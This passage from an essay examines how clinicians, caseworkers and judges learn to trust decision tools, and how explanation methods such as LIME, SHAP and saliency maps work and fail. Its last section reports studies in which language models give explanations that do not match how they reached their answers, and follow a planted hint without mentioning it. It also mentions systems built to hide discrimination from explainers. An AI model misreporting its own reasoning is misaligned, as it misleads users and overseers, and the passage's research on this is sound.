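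Before the trial, however, the workers had training with examples of when a score should not settle the matter, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. They therefore knew the tool's main blind spot from the start, whereas Allegheny's workers had to find out for themselves what their score left out. The training was available to every worker, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from it. The tool also gave no local explanations, which Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, had judged the most useful addition for Colorado screeners working with a similar score.

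### Two years of sepsis alerts

The clinicians who said they had learned about TREWS by watching it worked at one of five hospitals that used the alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, analysed records from all five between April 2018 and March 2020. The system raised alerts for 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the evaluated cases.

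That 38% measures clinicians' opinions at the time. When the researchers later applied a standard set of criteria to the records, they found sepsis in about a quarter of the patients with alerts. The system had flagged 82% of the patients who met those criteria. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on patients with sepsis, and the published counts imply that they confirmed about a quarter of those on patients without it. So clinicians could tell real alerts from false ones fairly well. But they could examine the patient before answering, so a doctor who had never seen TREWS might have done as well.

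Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis when the patient lacked certain key symptoms. This suggests that they relied mainly on their own assessment of the patient. Knowing when to trust the software would be especially useful with such patients, because examining them gives the doctor less information.

Clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours, and less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were useful, but clinicians who liked the tool from the start would also have had more recent contact with it. Clinicians were less likely to respond in time, however, when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

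Sustained use does show that clinicians found the TREWS alerts worth answering, which is far from universal. Mirugwe (2026) reports in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used competitor, missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Mirugwe blames alert fatigue and workload as much as the model. Still, those staff may have understood their system as well as the TREWS users understood theirs, since it can be reasonable to ignore alerts that are usually wrong.

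### Agreement as experience grows

Tracking how often people agree with a system over several years can help show whether they learn. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) did this at a large American hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan up the queue and displays the key image with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of these flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in only 2 to 3% of cases throughout.

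Learning from experience would produce this curve, since radiologists who found out which flagged patients had clots could have come to trust the flags for good reason. Some radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that continued use had taught them where their own tool goes wrong. But growing overreliance would produce the same curve, and so would hospital pressure to avoid missed diagnoses. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave all three possibilities open.

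Other details in the data make it doubtful that individual learning explains the whole fall. The average radiologist was active in the data for only 1.7 years, so many of those who accepted flags in later years were probably not the people who had rejected them at first. The developer also improved the interface during this period. And the median radiologist had few flags to learn from, signing only 5.4 of these scans a month. The software flagged about one scan in ten, which comes to roughly seven flags a year.

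The hospital's records also include how often radiologists hovered the mouse over the image behind a flag. Those who did so for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Those who hovered least (8% of alerts) and most (45%) both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least bypassed the tool, while those who hovered most checked it closely and found reasons to reject its flags. If so, two radiologists with the same rate of agreement could differ greatly in what they knew about the tool.

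Judges in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have relied less on risk assessments over time. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's study of more than one million criminal cases there, found that judges changed their practice noticeably at first, then drifted back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without money bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores influenced sentences in Virginia, but that judges appeared to use them less over time.

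Judges who used the scores less had not necessarily learned that the scores were poor. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes in its summary of the research that the Virginia judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A judge who thinks that youth calls for mercy can accept the prediction and still set it aside. Following a tool is no better evidence of understanding it than setting it aside is. In a study of bail decisions, the economist Alex Albright found that algorithms can change what judges do by shifting their incentives, as well as by giving them new information.

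Professionals are sometimes right to override a tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have been better at picking out what mattered in the case reports. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. As at the Allegheny hotline, overriding well may depend more on knowing the case than on understanding the tool.

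Repeated exposure to a system can also make professionals less attentive without teaching them anything about it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites research reporting that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. That research identifies workload and repeated exposure as causes of alert fatigue.

People may also learn from a system without learning much about it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that rates parts of a patient visit red, yellow or green. Clinicians who had the tool learned to avoid common mistakes over time. Part of the evidence is that the first rating in a visit was red less often. They may have become better clinicians or learned what triggers a red rating.

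Separating these possibilities requires a trial that varies how long each person has used the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour under repeated exposure. They define three effects that such a trial could estimate at any given point:

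- The immediate effect compares people who are using the tool for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had the tool all along with people who are using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the total effect of having had the tool all along. To estimate all three, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. The Colorado trial couldn't use this design because it randomised families, so the same workers kept switching between cases with and without a score. For AI Consult, researchers could take the tool away from some experienced users and have other doctors grade their visits. If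 the former users still made fewer mistakes than colleagues who had never used it, they would have learned more than how to avoid a red rating.

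## What watching cases can and cannot teach

Even an attentive nurse can learn little from a hundred alerts about how the software handles rare cases, because so small a sample will include few, if any, of them. The software's worst errors may be confined to a type of patient she seldom sees.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a user has seen n cases and the system got all of them right. Its error rate may be zero, or she may have been lucky. If the system errs on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that she sees no error in n of them is

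$$(1-p)^n$$

By the usual 95% standard, she can rule out any error rate that would have given her less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 cases, about 1%.

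*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. The approximation works for more than about 30 cases. With fewer, even the exact bound is very loose. The median radiologist in the lung-clot study got about seven flags a year, and even if all seven were correct, the false-flag rate could be as high as 35%.

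The same formula gives the number of cases someone needs for a given chance of seeing a rare event. Hertwig and Wulff's *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* gives the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children. A physician would have to give 23,024 injections to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one seizure.

The 3/n bound is the highest error rate still consistent with seeing no errors in n cases, so it is a poor basis for choosing between systems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons made this way can be incoherent. A new tool with 30 error-free cases gets a bound of 10% and an old one with 300 gets 1%, but the difference reflects only the number of cases observed.

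Most systems make errors, often more on some patients than on others. Suppose a system errs on 20% of patients whose drugs slow the heart, and these patients make up 3% of cases. A user will then meet such an error in 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.6% of her cases. The chance that she meets none in 100 cases is 0.994¹⁰⁰, or 55%. If she learns the outcome in only a third of cases, picked at random, she can detect such an error in only 0.2% of her cases, and the chance that she detects none in 100 rises to 82%.

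| Cases seen | Chance of having seen no such error, all outcomes known | The same, a third of outcomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 82% |
| 500 | 5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 14% |

She can't recognise a pattern from one of these errors. After 500 cases she will have seen about 15 patients on such drugs and three errors among them. If the system also errs on 5% of everyone else, she will have seen another 24 errors, and she has to notice that three of the 27 have something in common. Even if she does, three errors in 15 patients are compatible with an error rate anywhere between about 4% and 48%. To be 95% sure that the system errs on fewer than 10% of these patients, she would have to see 30 of them without an error, which would take about 1,000 cases.

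The hotline workers who reran a score with one relative left out avoided some of this waiting because they chose what to test. But no rerun could show them whether a score was right, because checking that requires outcomes.

### When outcomes are missing or misleading

The chest radiologists could check a mark against the scan within minutes. Many users can't check an output, and they may learn nothing from the cases they see, however many there are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this problem. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers had told the chatbot which answers to argue for, so it was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

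When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots were equally persuasive. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so people had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Professionals usually have more, whereas the first experiment used undergraduates. Participants also had only five conversations, far fewer than a ward nurse's hundred alerts. Without feedback, though, more conversations would probably not have helped much, since each would have left people just as unsure whether the advice was right.

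Late outcomes cause a different problem. An Allegheny County screener who waits two years for an outcome will have handled many other families by then, and may not remember why she agreed or disagreed with the score. Prompt outcomes don't guarantee learning either. In one experiment, physicians stuck with an AI's error even though the outcomes contradicted it.

People often see outcomes only for the cases they acted on. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A child-welfare office learns much more about the families it investigates than about those it turns away. In the worked example, the user learned the outcomes of a random third of cases. If she instead hears only about patients who set off an alert, and the system's errors are all patients it failed to flag, she will never see an error, however many cases she follows.

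When professionals see outcomes only for the cases they approve, undue distrust of a system also tends to last longer than undue trust. Suppose a loan officer follows a system whose approved applicants default 10% of the time, which the bank considers acceptable. If two or more of her first five borrowers default, she stops following it. About 8% of officers would have a start this bad by chance. Once they refuse the applicants the system approves, they can't see that 90% of them would have repaid, so they go on distrusting the system. An officer who trusts it too much keeps granting loans, so she keeps getting evidence that could correct her.

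Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a cold one either. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, suggest it is one reason people in gambling experiments choose the safe option more often when they see only what their own choice paid. Showing them what the other option would have paid reduces this caution. A hospital can sometimes give its staff similar feedback by following up patients whose alerts the staff dismissed, but a bank can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

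Acting on an output can also change the outcome. Suppose that 40 of 100 sepsis alerts are real, and that prompt antibiotics stop 30 of those patients from getting visibly worse. A nurse who judges the alerts by who deteriorates will count 10 as correct and conclude that 90% are false. The system therefore looks less accurate when the ward responds well. In other settings, acting on an output can make a system look more accurate than it is. A high Allegheny score may help to bring about the foster care placement it predicted, because an investigation can lead to a placement. Watching more cases doesn't correct these errors. That requires comparing similar cases in which people did and did not have the output, as the Colorado trial did by hiding scores for some families.

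All of this assumes that the system stays the same. When the developer releases a new version, earlier cases may no longer be a guide. A user who has seen 500 cases without an error, only 40 of them since an update, can be sure only that the current error rate is below about 7.5%. She may not know that she has to start counting again, just as some hotline workers still believed that their score used welfare records after the county had removed them. If the developer updates the tool every year and outcomes take two years to appear, every outcome she learns about comes from a version no longer in use.

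Relying only on recent cases helps protect a professional from outdated lessons, but it also gives her a smaller sample, so she is less likely to have seen a rare error. If she doesn't know when the system changed, she can't easily tell which risk is greater.

### Being told the odds and living with them

Even a user who sees every outcome may not weigh outcomes by how often they occur. Psychologists have studied this with gambles. Some people read what each option pays and with what probability before choosing, while others have to learn what two buttons on a screen pay by pressing them. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who press the buttons tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. This difference is called the description–experience gap. Hertwig and Wulff cite a meta-analysis in which choices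 in the two conditions differed by 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and by 7 points when both were risky.

The sampling problem is again part of the cause. People who can press the buttons as often as they like typically stop after 11 to 19 draws. In 15 draws from one option, an outcome with a probability of 10% has a 21% chance of never appearing and a 55% chance of appearing less than 10% of the time.

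Some researchers think that sampling error explains the whole gap in these experiments. The evidence that Hertwig and Erev review is mixed. When people drew 50 or 100 times, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Showing readers exactly what the button-pressers had seen removed the gap in one study, but in another it did so only for small samples. In a different design, where people saw what both options paid after every choice, rare outcomes still had too little influence after a hundred rounds. Small samples can't explain this result unless people use only a small part of what they have seen.

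People may well notice a rare outcome and still give it too little weight. When asked how often the rare outcome had come up, people gave estimates that were about right or slightly too high, so they had noticed it. But the leading models in a competition to predict choices from experience all assumed that people recall about five past results for each option and pick the option that did better. In the worked example, a user who relied on five random memories would have a 97% chance of recalling none of the errors on patients with heart-slowing drugs, even after thousands of cases. If she thought specifically of five patients on those drugs, the chance would fall to 33%, but she would first have to know that the drug mattered.

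The description-experience gap lets us predict fairly clearly how people will respond to a reliable system. A doctor who has only read that the system is wrong in 5% of cases will worry about those errors more than she should, and may check outputs that don't need checking. After some months of correct outputs, she will worry too little and start following the system when it is wrong. Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most people who get feedback behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

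With a noisy alert, the predictions are reversed, because the rare event is now a correct output. Told that 15 in 100 alerts are real, a new nurse may hurry to every bed. A nurse who has answered hundreds of them will tend to act as if fewer than 15 were real, even if she could state the figure correctly. So the same bias could produce overreliance on a system that is usually right and disuse of one that is usually wrong. (A chance of 15% is a little higher than those in the gambles that Hertwig and Erev use to illustrate the gap, where the rare outcome had a probability of 10% or less.)

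Most professionals have both a stated figure about a system and their own experience of it. Hertwig and Wulff report that experience often overrides the description, and that a warning works better at the start than after a run of safe experiences. This is a reason to tell staff about a system's weak spots before they first use it. One bad experience can also make people overcautious for a time. Drivers who have had a severe collision are less likely to speed for about two months, but they relax as uneventful trips accumulate. A doctor whose system has just missed a serious illness may react similarly.

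These predictions come from choices between sums of money, where people have no other information. Researchers have also found gaps between description and experience in medical judgments, and have looked for one with phishing warnings, but Hertwig and Wulff note that not all such gaps involve giving rare events too much or too little weight. The predictions also don't apply to rare cases that a description leaves out. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often a system is wrong about patients on heart-slowing drugs, so a doctor who has read only that figure can't give those errors too much or too little weight.

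### Can a track record stand in for reasons?

People learn slowly from cases, but the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against asking for reasons instead. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use such drugs because they have been shown to help. London thought decision systems should be treated the same way, and called it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate model merely because people can understand it.

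London also thinks that medical theories are less trustworthy than they look. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, a harmful practice, because they were convinced that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false.

London's argument is much stronger because the track record he has in mind comes from formal testing, not from one doctor's memory. A study that follows 10,000 patients would include about 300 on heart-slowing drugs, with 60 errors among them, and analysing that group separately would clearly show the pattern. The study can also follow patients who set off no alert. By contrast, a doctor who says she doesn't need reasons because the tool has "always worked" for her has very little evidence.

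But even a formal study may not show how a system will perform in a new place or after an update. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on this debate and found no consensus. One objection they report is that a drug's effect usually carries over from one hospital to the next, while a model's accuracy may not. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare their patients with those in the training data, and that explaining an output doesn't make a model work in new places. Both points are fair, but comparing patients' ages and ethnicity would not have revealed the lighting problem. Somebody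 has to test the system again where people use it, and after each update.

The main reply to London concerns the individual patient. In *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025), a doctor favours one treatment and a highly accurate system recommends another. If the system gives no reasons, she can keep to her own judgment, knowing that the system is more often right, or defer to it without knowing where her judgment went wrong. If it gives reasons, she can examine them. She might learn that the system took account of the patient's ethnicity, look into this and discover a genetic risk she had overlooked, or she might see that the system had made a mistake.

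Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a doctor 90%. Going by those figures, she should defer to the system whenever they disagree. But if the system is right only 80% of the time for patients on a heart-slowing drug, and she is still right 90% of the time, she should keep to her own judgment for those patients. The system's record helps her see this only if someone has broken it down by whether patients take the drug, and there may be too few such patients to do that. An explanation could help her with the first such patient she sees. If the system gives a normal heart rate as its main reason for a low risk score, and she knows the drug slows the heart, she can discount the score without having seen the system make an error.

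Patients may also want to dispute a single case. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm argue that patients' right to contest an AI decision should determine how much hospitals must disclose.

Blackman and Veerapen doubt that doctors need explanations of a system's output. They argue that a doctor who has other information about the patient can weigh an unexplained output alongside it, while a doctor who has none can't judge an explanation either and has to rely on the system's record anyway. The second claim seems right, but the first overlooks the doctor with the heart-rate patient, who has the relevant knowledge but can't tell whether the system has already allowed for the drug. Blackman and Veerapen concede that an explanation might make her assessment easier, so the disagreement is partly about how much it would help.

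They also argue mathematically that explainability can never improve performance, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. This is true, but the best explainable model may perform just as well. The argument also applies only to models working alone, whereas patients depend on what the doctor does with the output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, make this their central objection to London. A doctor may reject an accurate system because she can't understand it, and then its accuracy doesn't help her patients. London could reply that doctor and system should therefore be tested together, and the results would again be a track record.

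The case for giving reasons depends heavily on whether the reasons are faithful. Lim and colleagues restrict their argument to faithful explanations, and they accept that the most accurate models may never offer any. They compare a system that can produce a plausible justification for every output to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions, which would not make anyone trust her more. Hatherley and colleagues favour understandable systems but have similar doubts about explanations added afterwards to an opaque model. Highlighting the suspicious part of a breast scan gives a physician who disagrees with the model little reason to change her mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more hopeful, arguing that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves and justify their decisions.

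Even a faithful reason can be useless if the doctor can't connect it with anything she knows. Lim and colleagues discuss a system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton. That might be a sensible proxy for fitness or an accident of the training data, and the doctor has no way to tell. If she disagrees with the recommendation, she could defer to the system, overrule it or seek a colleague's opinion, the three responses that Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish. A second opinion gives her new evidence about the patient even when she can't make sense of the system's reasons.

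Both sides cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. A doctor watching the model would have seen its predictions come true for as long as that care continued. They would have started to fail only once someone relied on the score to withhold it. If she had seen asthma listed as a reason for a low score, she could have objected at the first patient. London replies that the model was right about patients who receive the usual treatment, and that the mistake is using it for a decision it was never tested on. Avoiding untested uses is a good rule, but a hospital can follow it only if it notices that the new use differs from the tested one, and in this case seeing asthma listed as a reason for low risk would have alerted it.

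## How explanation methods work and what they leave out

An explanation that lists asthma as a reason for a low risk score helps a doctor only if the software used asthma to calculate the score. She usually can't be sure it did, because such explanations tend to come from a second program, which feeds the system altered versions of the case and infers the reasons from how the output changes. Several such methods are in common use, and they measure different things about the system even when their displays look alike.

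### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a decision, LIME needs only the case and the ability to run the system. It makes thousands of copies of the case, each with some inputs left out, and runs the system on all of them. For a text it deletes words, and for an image it greys out patches. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a handful of inputs and counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In one example, a system predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

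The weighted sum describes the system only near this one case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the system's behaviour is complicated even there, no simple sum will match it. They suggest also showing users how well the sum fits, which LIME can measure.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the method behind the bar chart that most of the German cardiologists preferred, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) call it the most commonly used technique for explaining individual outputs in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It applies the same rule to divide the difference between a patient's score and a baseline, usually the average score, among the inputs.

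Suppose a risk score is 10 for a patient with neither of two findings, 30 with finding A only, 20 with finding B only and 60 with both. A patient with both scores 50 points above the baseline of 10. Adding A first raises the score by 20, from 10 to 30, and adding it after B raises the score by 40, from 20 to 60. A's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 30. B raises the score by 10 if added first and by 30 if added second, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values add up to the full 50 points.

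With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee favour this rule because it is the only one with three properties they consider desirable. The values add up to the score, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's value can't fall if the system changes so that the input contributes more.

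Now suppose B turns out to be a laboratory error. A clinician who has seen "+20" beside it will probably expect the score to fall by 20, but it falls by 30, from 60 to 30. The 20 is an average of B's effect with A and its effect without A, and this patient has A.

Other systems would have given her the same two bars, 30 for A and 20 for B:

| How the findings combine | Neither | A only | B only | Both | If B is removed from the full case, the score |
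|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | falls by 30 |
| They add up | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | falls by 20 |
| They overlap | 10 | 60 | 50 | 60 | stays the same |
| B offsets A | 10 | 70 | 60 | 60 | rises by 10 |

The clinician can't tell from the bars which of these systems she is using, so she can't predict what her system would do if the case changed. She can't even be sure whether removing B would raise or lower the score.

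In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general. Their result covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a related method often used on images. For models as flexible as neural networks, any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the case. Someone who knows only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a guess at whether raising an input would raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients also did little better than guessing in the paper's experiments with neural networks trained on standard datasets. LIME and simpler methods could do better on tables of data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the system again, as often as necessary. The hotline workers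 in Allegheny County did this when they left a relative out and reran the score.

LIME would give different numbers for the same patient. If it tries all four combinations of findings equally often and halves a copy's weight for each finding removed, it gives about 33 for A and 23 for B. If it puts nearly all the weight on the copies closest to the patient, the figures approach 40 and 30, the effects of removing each finding alone, much as in the calculation behind the TREWS stars. The clinician can use these two figures to answer the question about the laboratory error, but they add up to 70, although the two findings together raised the score by only 50.

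Real patients always have some heart rate, so SHAP also needs a definition of an "absent" input. Suppose a score is 60 if a doctor has ordered a blood culture and 10 otherwise, and fever has no effect on it. Half the patients have both a fever and an order, and the other half have neither, so the average score is 35. For a patient with both, SHAP has 25 points to divide. One version fills in an absent input with values from other patients, regardless of what else is known about this one, and gives all 25 points to the order. Another version uses only values from patients who match this one on the known inputs. Since fever predicts an order perfectly here, fever and the order get 12.5 points each. A nurse who sees the second result could wrongly conclude that fever affects the score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but some of their methods for calculating it assume that the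 inputs are unrelated, which produces the first version's result.

LIME and the usual versions of SHAP also run the system on combinations of inputs that no real patient would have. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites earlier work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a system that discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases. Both methods then produce explanations that hide the discrimination.

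Readers may not understand an attribution even when it is calculated correctly. Abba Omar and colleagues asked 124 people on a graduate course to build explanations for a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. Most used the technical libraries competently, but the researchers judged most of the explanations largely incomprehensible to non-technical users.

### Saliency maps

For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients as the picture fades in from a blank image. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and produces broader patches of colour. Some systems that answer questions about images instead display attention, the weight the model gives to each part of the picture as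 it writes its answer.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a network's output, but not what the network detected there. A radiologist can't tell from a bright spot on a lung whether the network responded to a nodule or a blood vessel. If the map accurately reflects what the network used, it can still be enough to settle simpler questions, such as whether a bone-age tool uses the wrist.

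In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The pattern of positive and negative values broke down, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. So a map that follows the border of the heart in a medical image may reflect only the outline in the image, not anything the network learned.

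Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these results may come from the test images rather than the methods. If a picture contains one digit on a black background, for example, the maps of very different networks may all mark the digit because there is nothing else to mark. Researchers still use the randomised network as one control among several. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, combines it with a removal test, which replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest and checks whether the output falls more than when the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, explains that painting over pixels with a fixed value can distort the results of removal tests, because the network may react to the strange image instead of the missing information.

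Attention maps have done poorly in recent tests on chest X-rays. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid one small square of an X-ray at a time, recorded how much this changed a model's answer, and compared the changes with the model's attention map. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and in one general-purpose model, attention was slightly lower where hiding the image changed the answer more (correlations of −0.05 to −0.17). For the MedGemma versions, the correlations were slightly positive on a second set of X-rays, so the maps are better described as uninformative than as reversed. A fifth model's attention did match the squares that affected its answer, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time.

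To show that their tests could detect a good map, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied some of them to two older networks trained only to classify chest X-rays. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. This is a fairly low standard, since one network met it with only about 21% of its maps' heat inside the outlines, about the same share as the best MedGemma map.

### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

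A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would have changed the system's decision. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write this as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where x is the case, f is the system and d measures how far apart two cases are. The software searches for such a case and displays it, usually as a short list of altered values.

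Suppose that the risk score from the Shapley example raises an alert at 40. The patient with both findings scores 60, and removing B lowers the score to 30, so "no alert without B" is a valid counterfactual. The clinician could not have learned this from the bar of 20, and the software can confirm it by running the system on the altered case. But "no alert without A" is equally valid, and a clinician who sees only one of the two may conclude that the other finding doesn't matter. A counterfactual also covers just one altered case, and which case counts as closest depends on how the developer compares, say, a five-year difference in age with a small change in potassium. It is also no guide to treatment, because lowering a laboratory value might stop the alert without making the patient any safer.

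Some systems display similar past cases instead, often with their outcomes. The software compares the new case with a stored collection, using either the raw measurements or the network's internal description of each case, and retrieves the nearest ones. In most systems this search is added afterwards, and the network does not use the retrieved cases to calculate the score. Other models learn a set of typical examples, called prototypes, and calculate the output from how closely the new case resembles each one, so the displayed prototypes are part of the calculation.

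Similar cases come closer to observed behaviour than any other explanation, because the user sees real patients and what happened to them. However, the system chooses which patients to show. If a network ignores a drug that slows the heart, it may match a patient on that drug with patients who have a normal heart rate without it. Their good outcomes would then make the patient's low score look right when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed another use of cases. Software picks a small, varied set and shows each case with its LIME explanation, to give the user a picture of the whole system.

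### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write their own explanations. The user supplies a case and asks for an answer with reasons. The model may write the reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) or after it. The explanation is fluent prose, which is easier to read than a bar chart. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the process that produced the answer.

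Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the facts a model cites affect its answer, using 150 medical exam questions and six models. Each model answered and cited clinical facts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then deleted those facts from the question one at a time and asked again. In one question, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, the model cited both, but only deleting the heart defect changed its answer. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited facts changed the answer when deleted.

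In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing a stated reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time. They also added a false hint to the questions, such as "The correct answer is option B." The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

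The hint experiment is stronger evidence than the deletions. A deletion may have no effect because the remaining facts were enough for the same answer, as with the overlapping findings in the table, where B matters but removing it from the full case changes nothing. Easy questions may likewise contain more clues than a model needs, which could explain why deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones in the study by Bolla and colleagues. They suspect instead that the models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A language model can also ignore the question's text and answer from what it already knows, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

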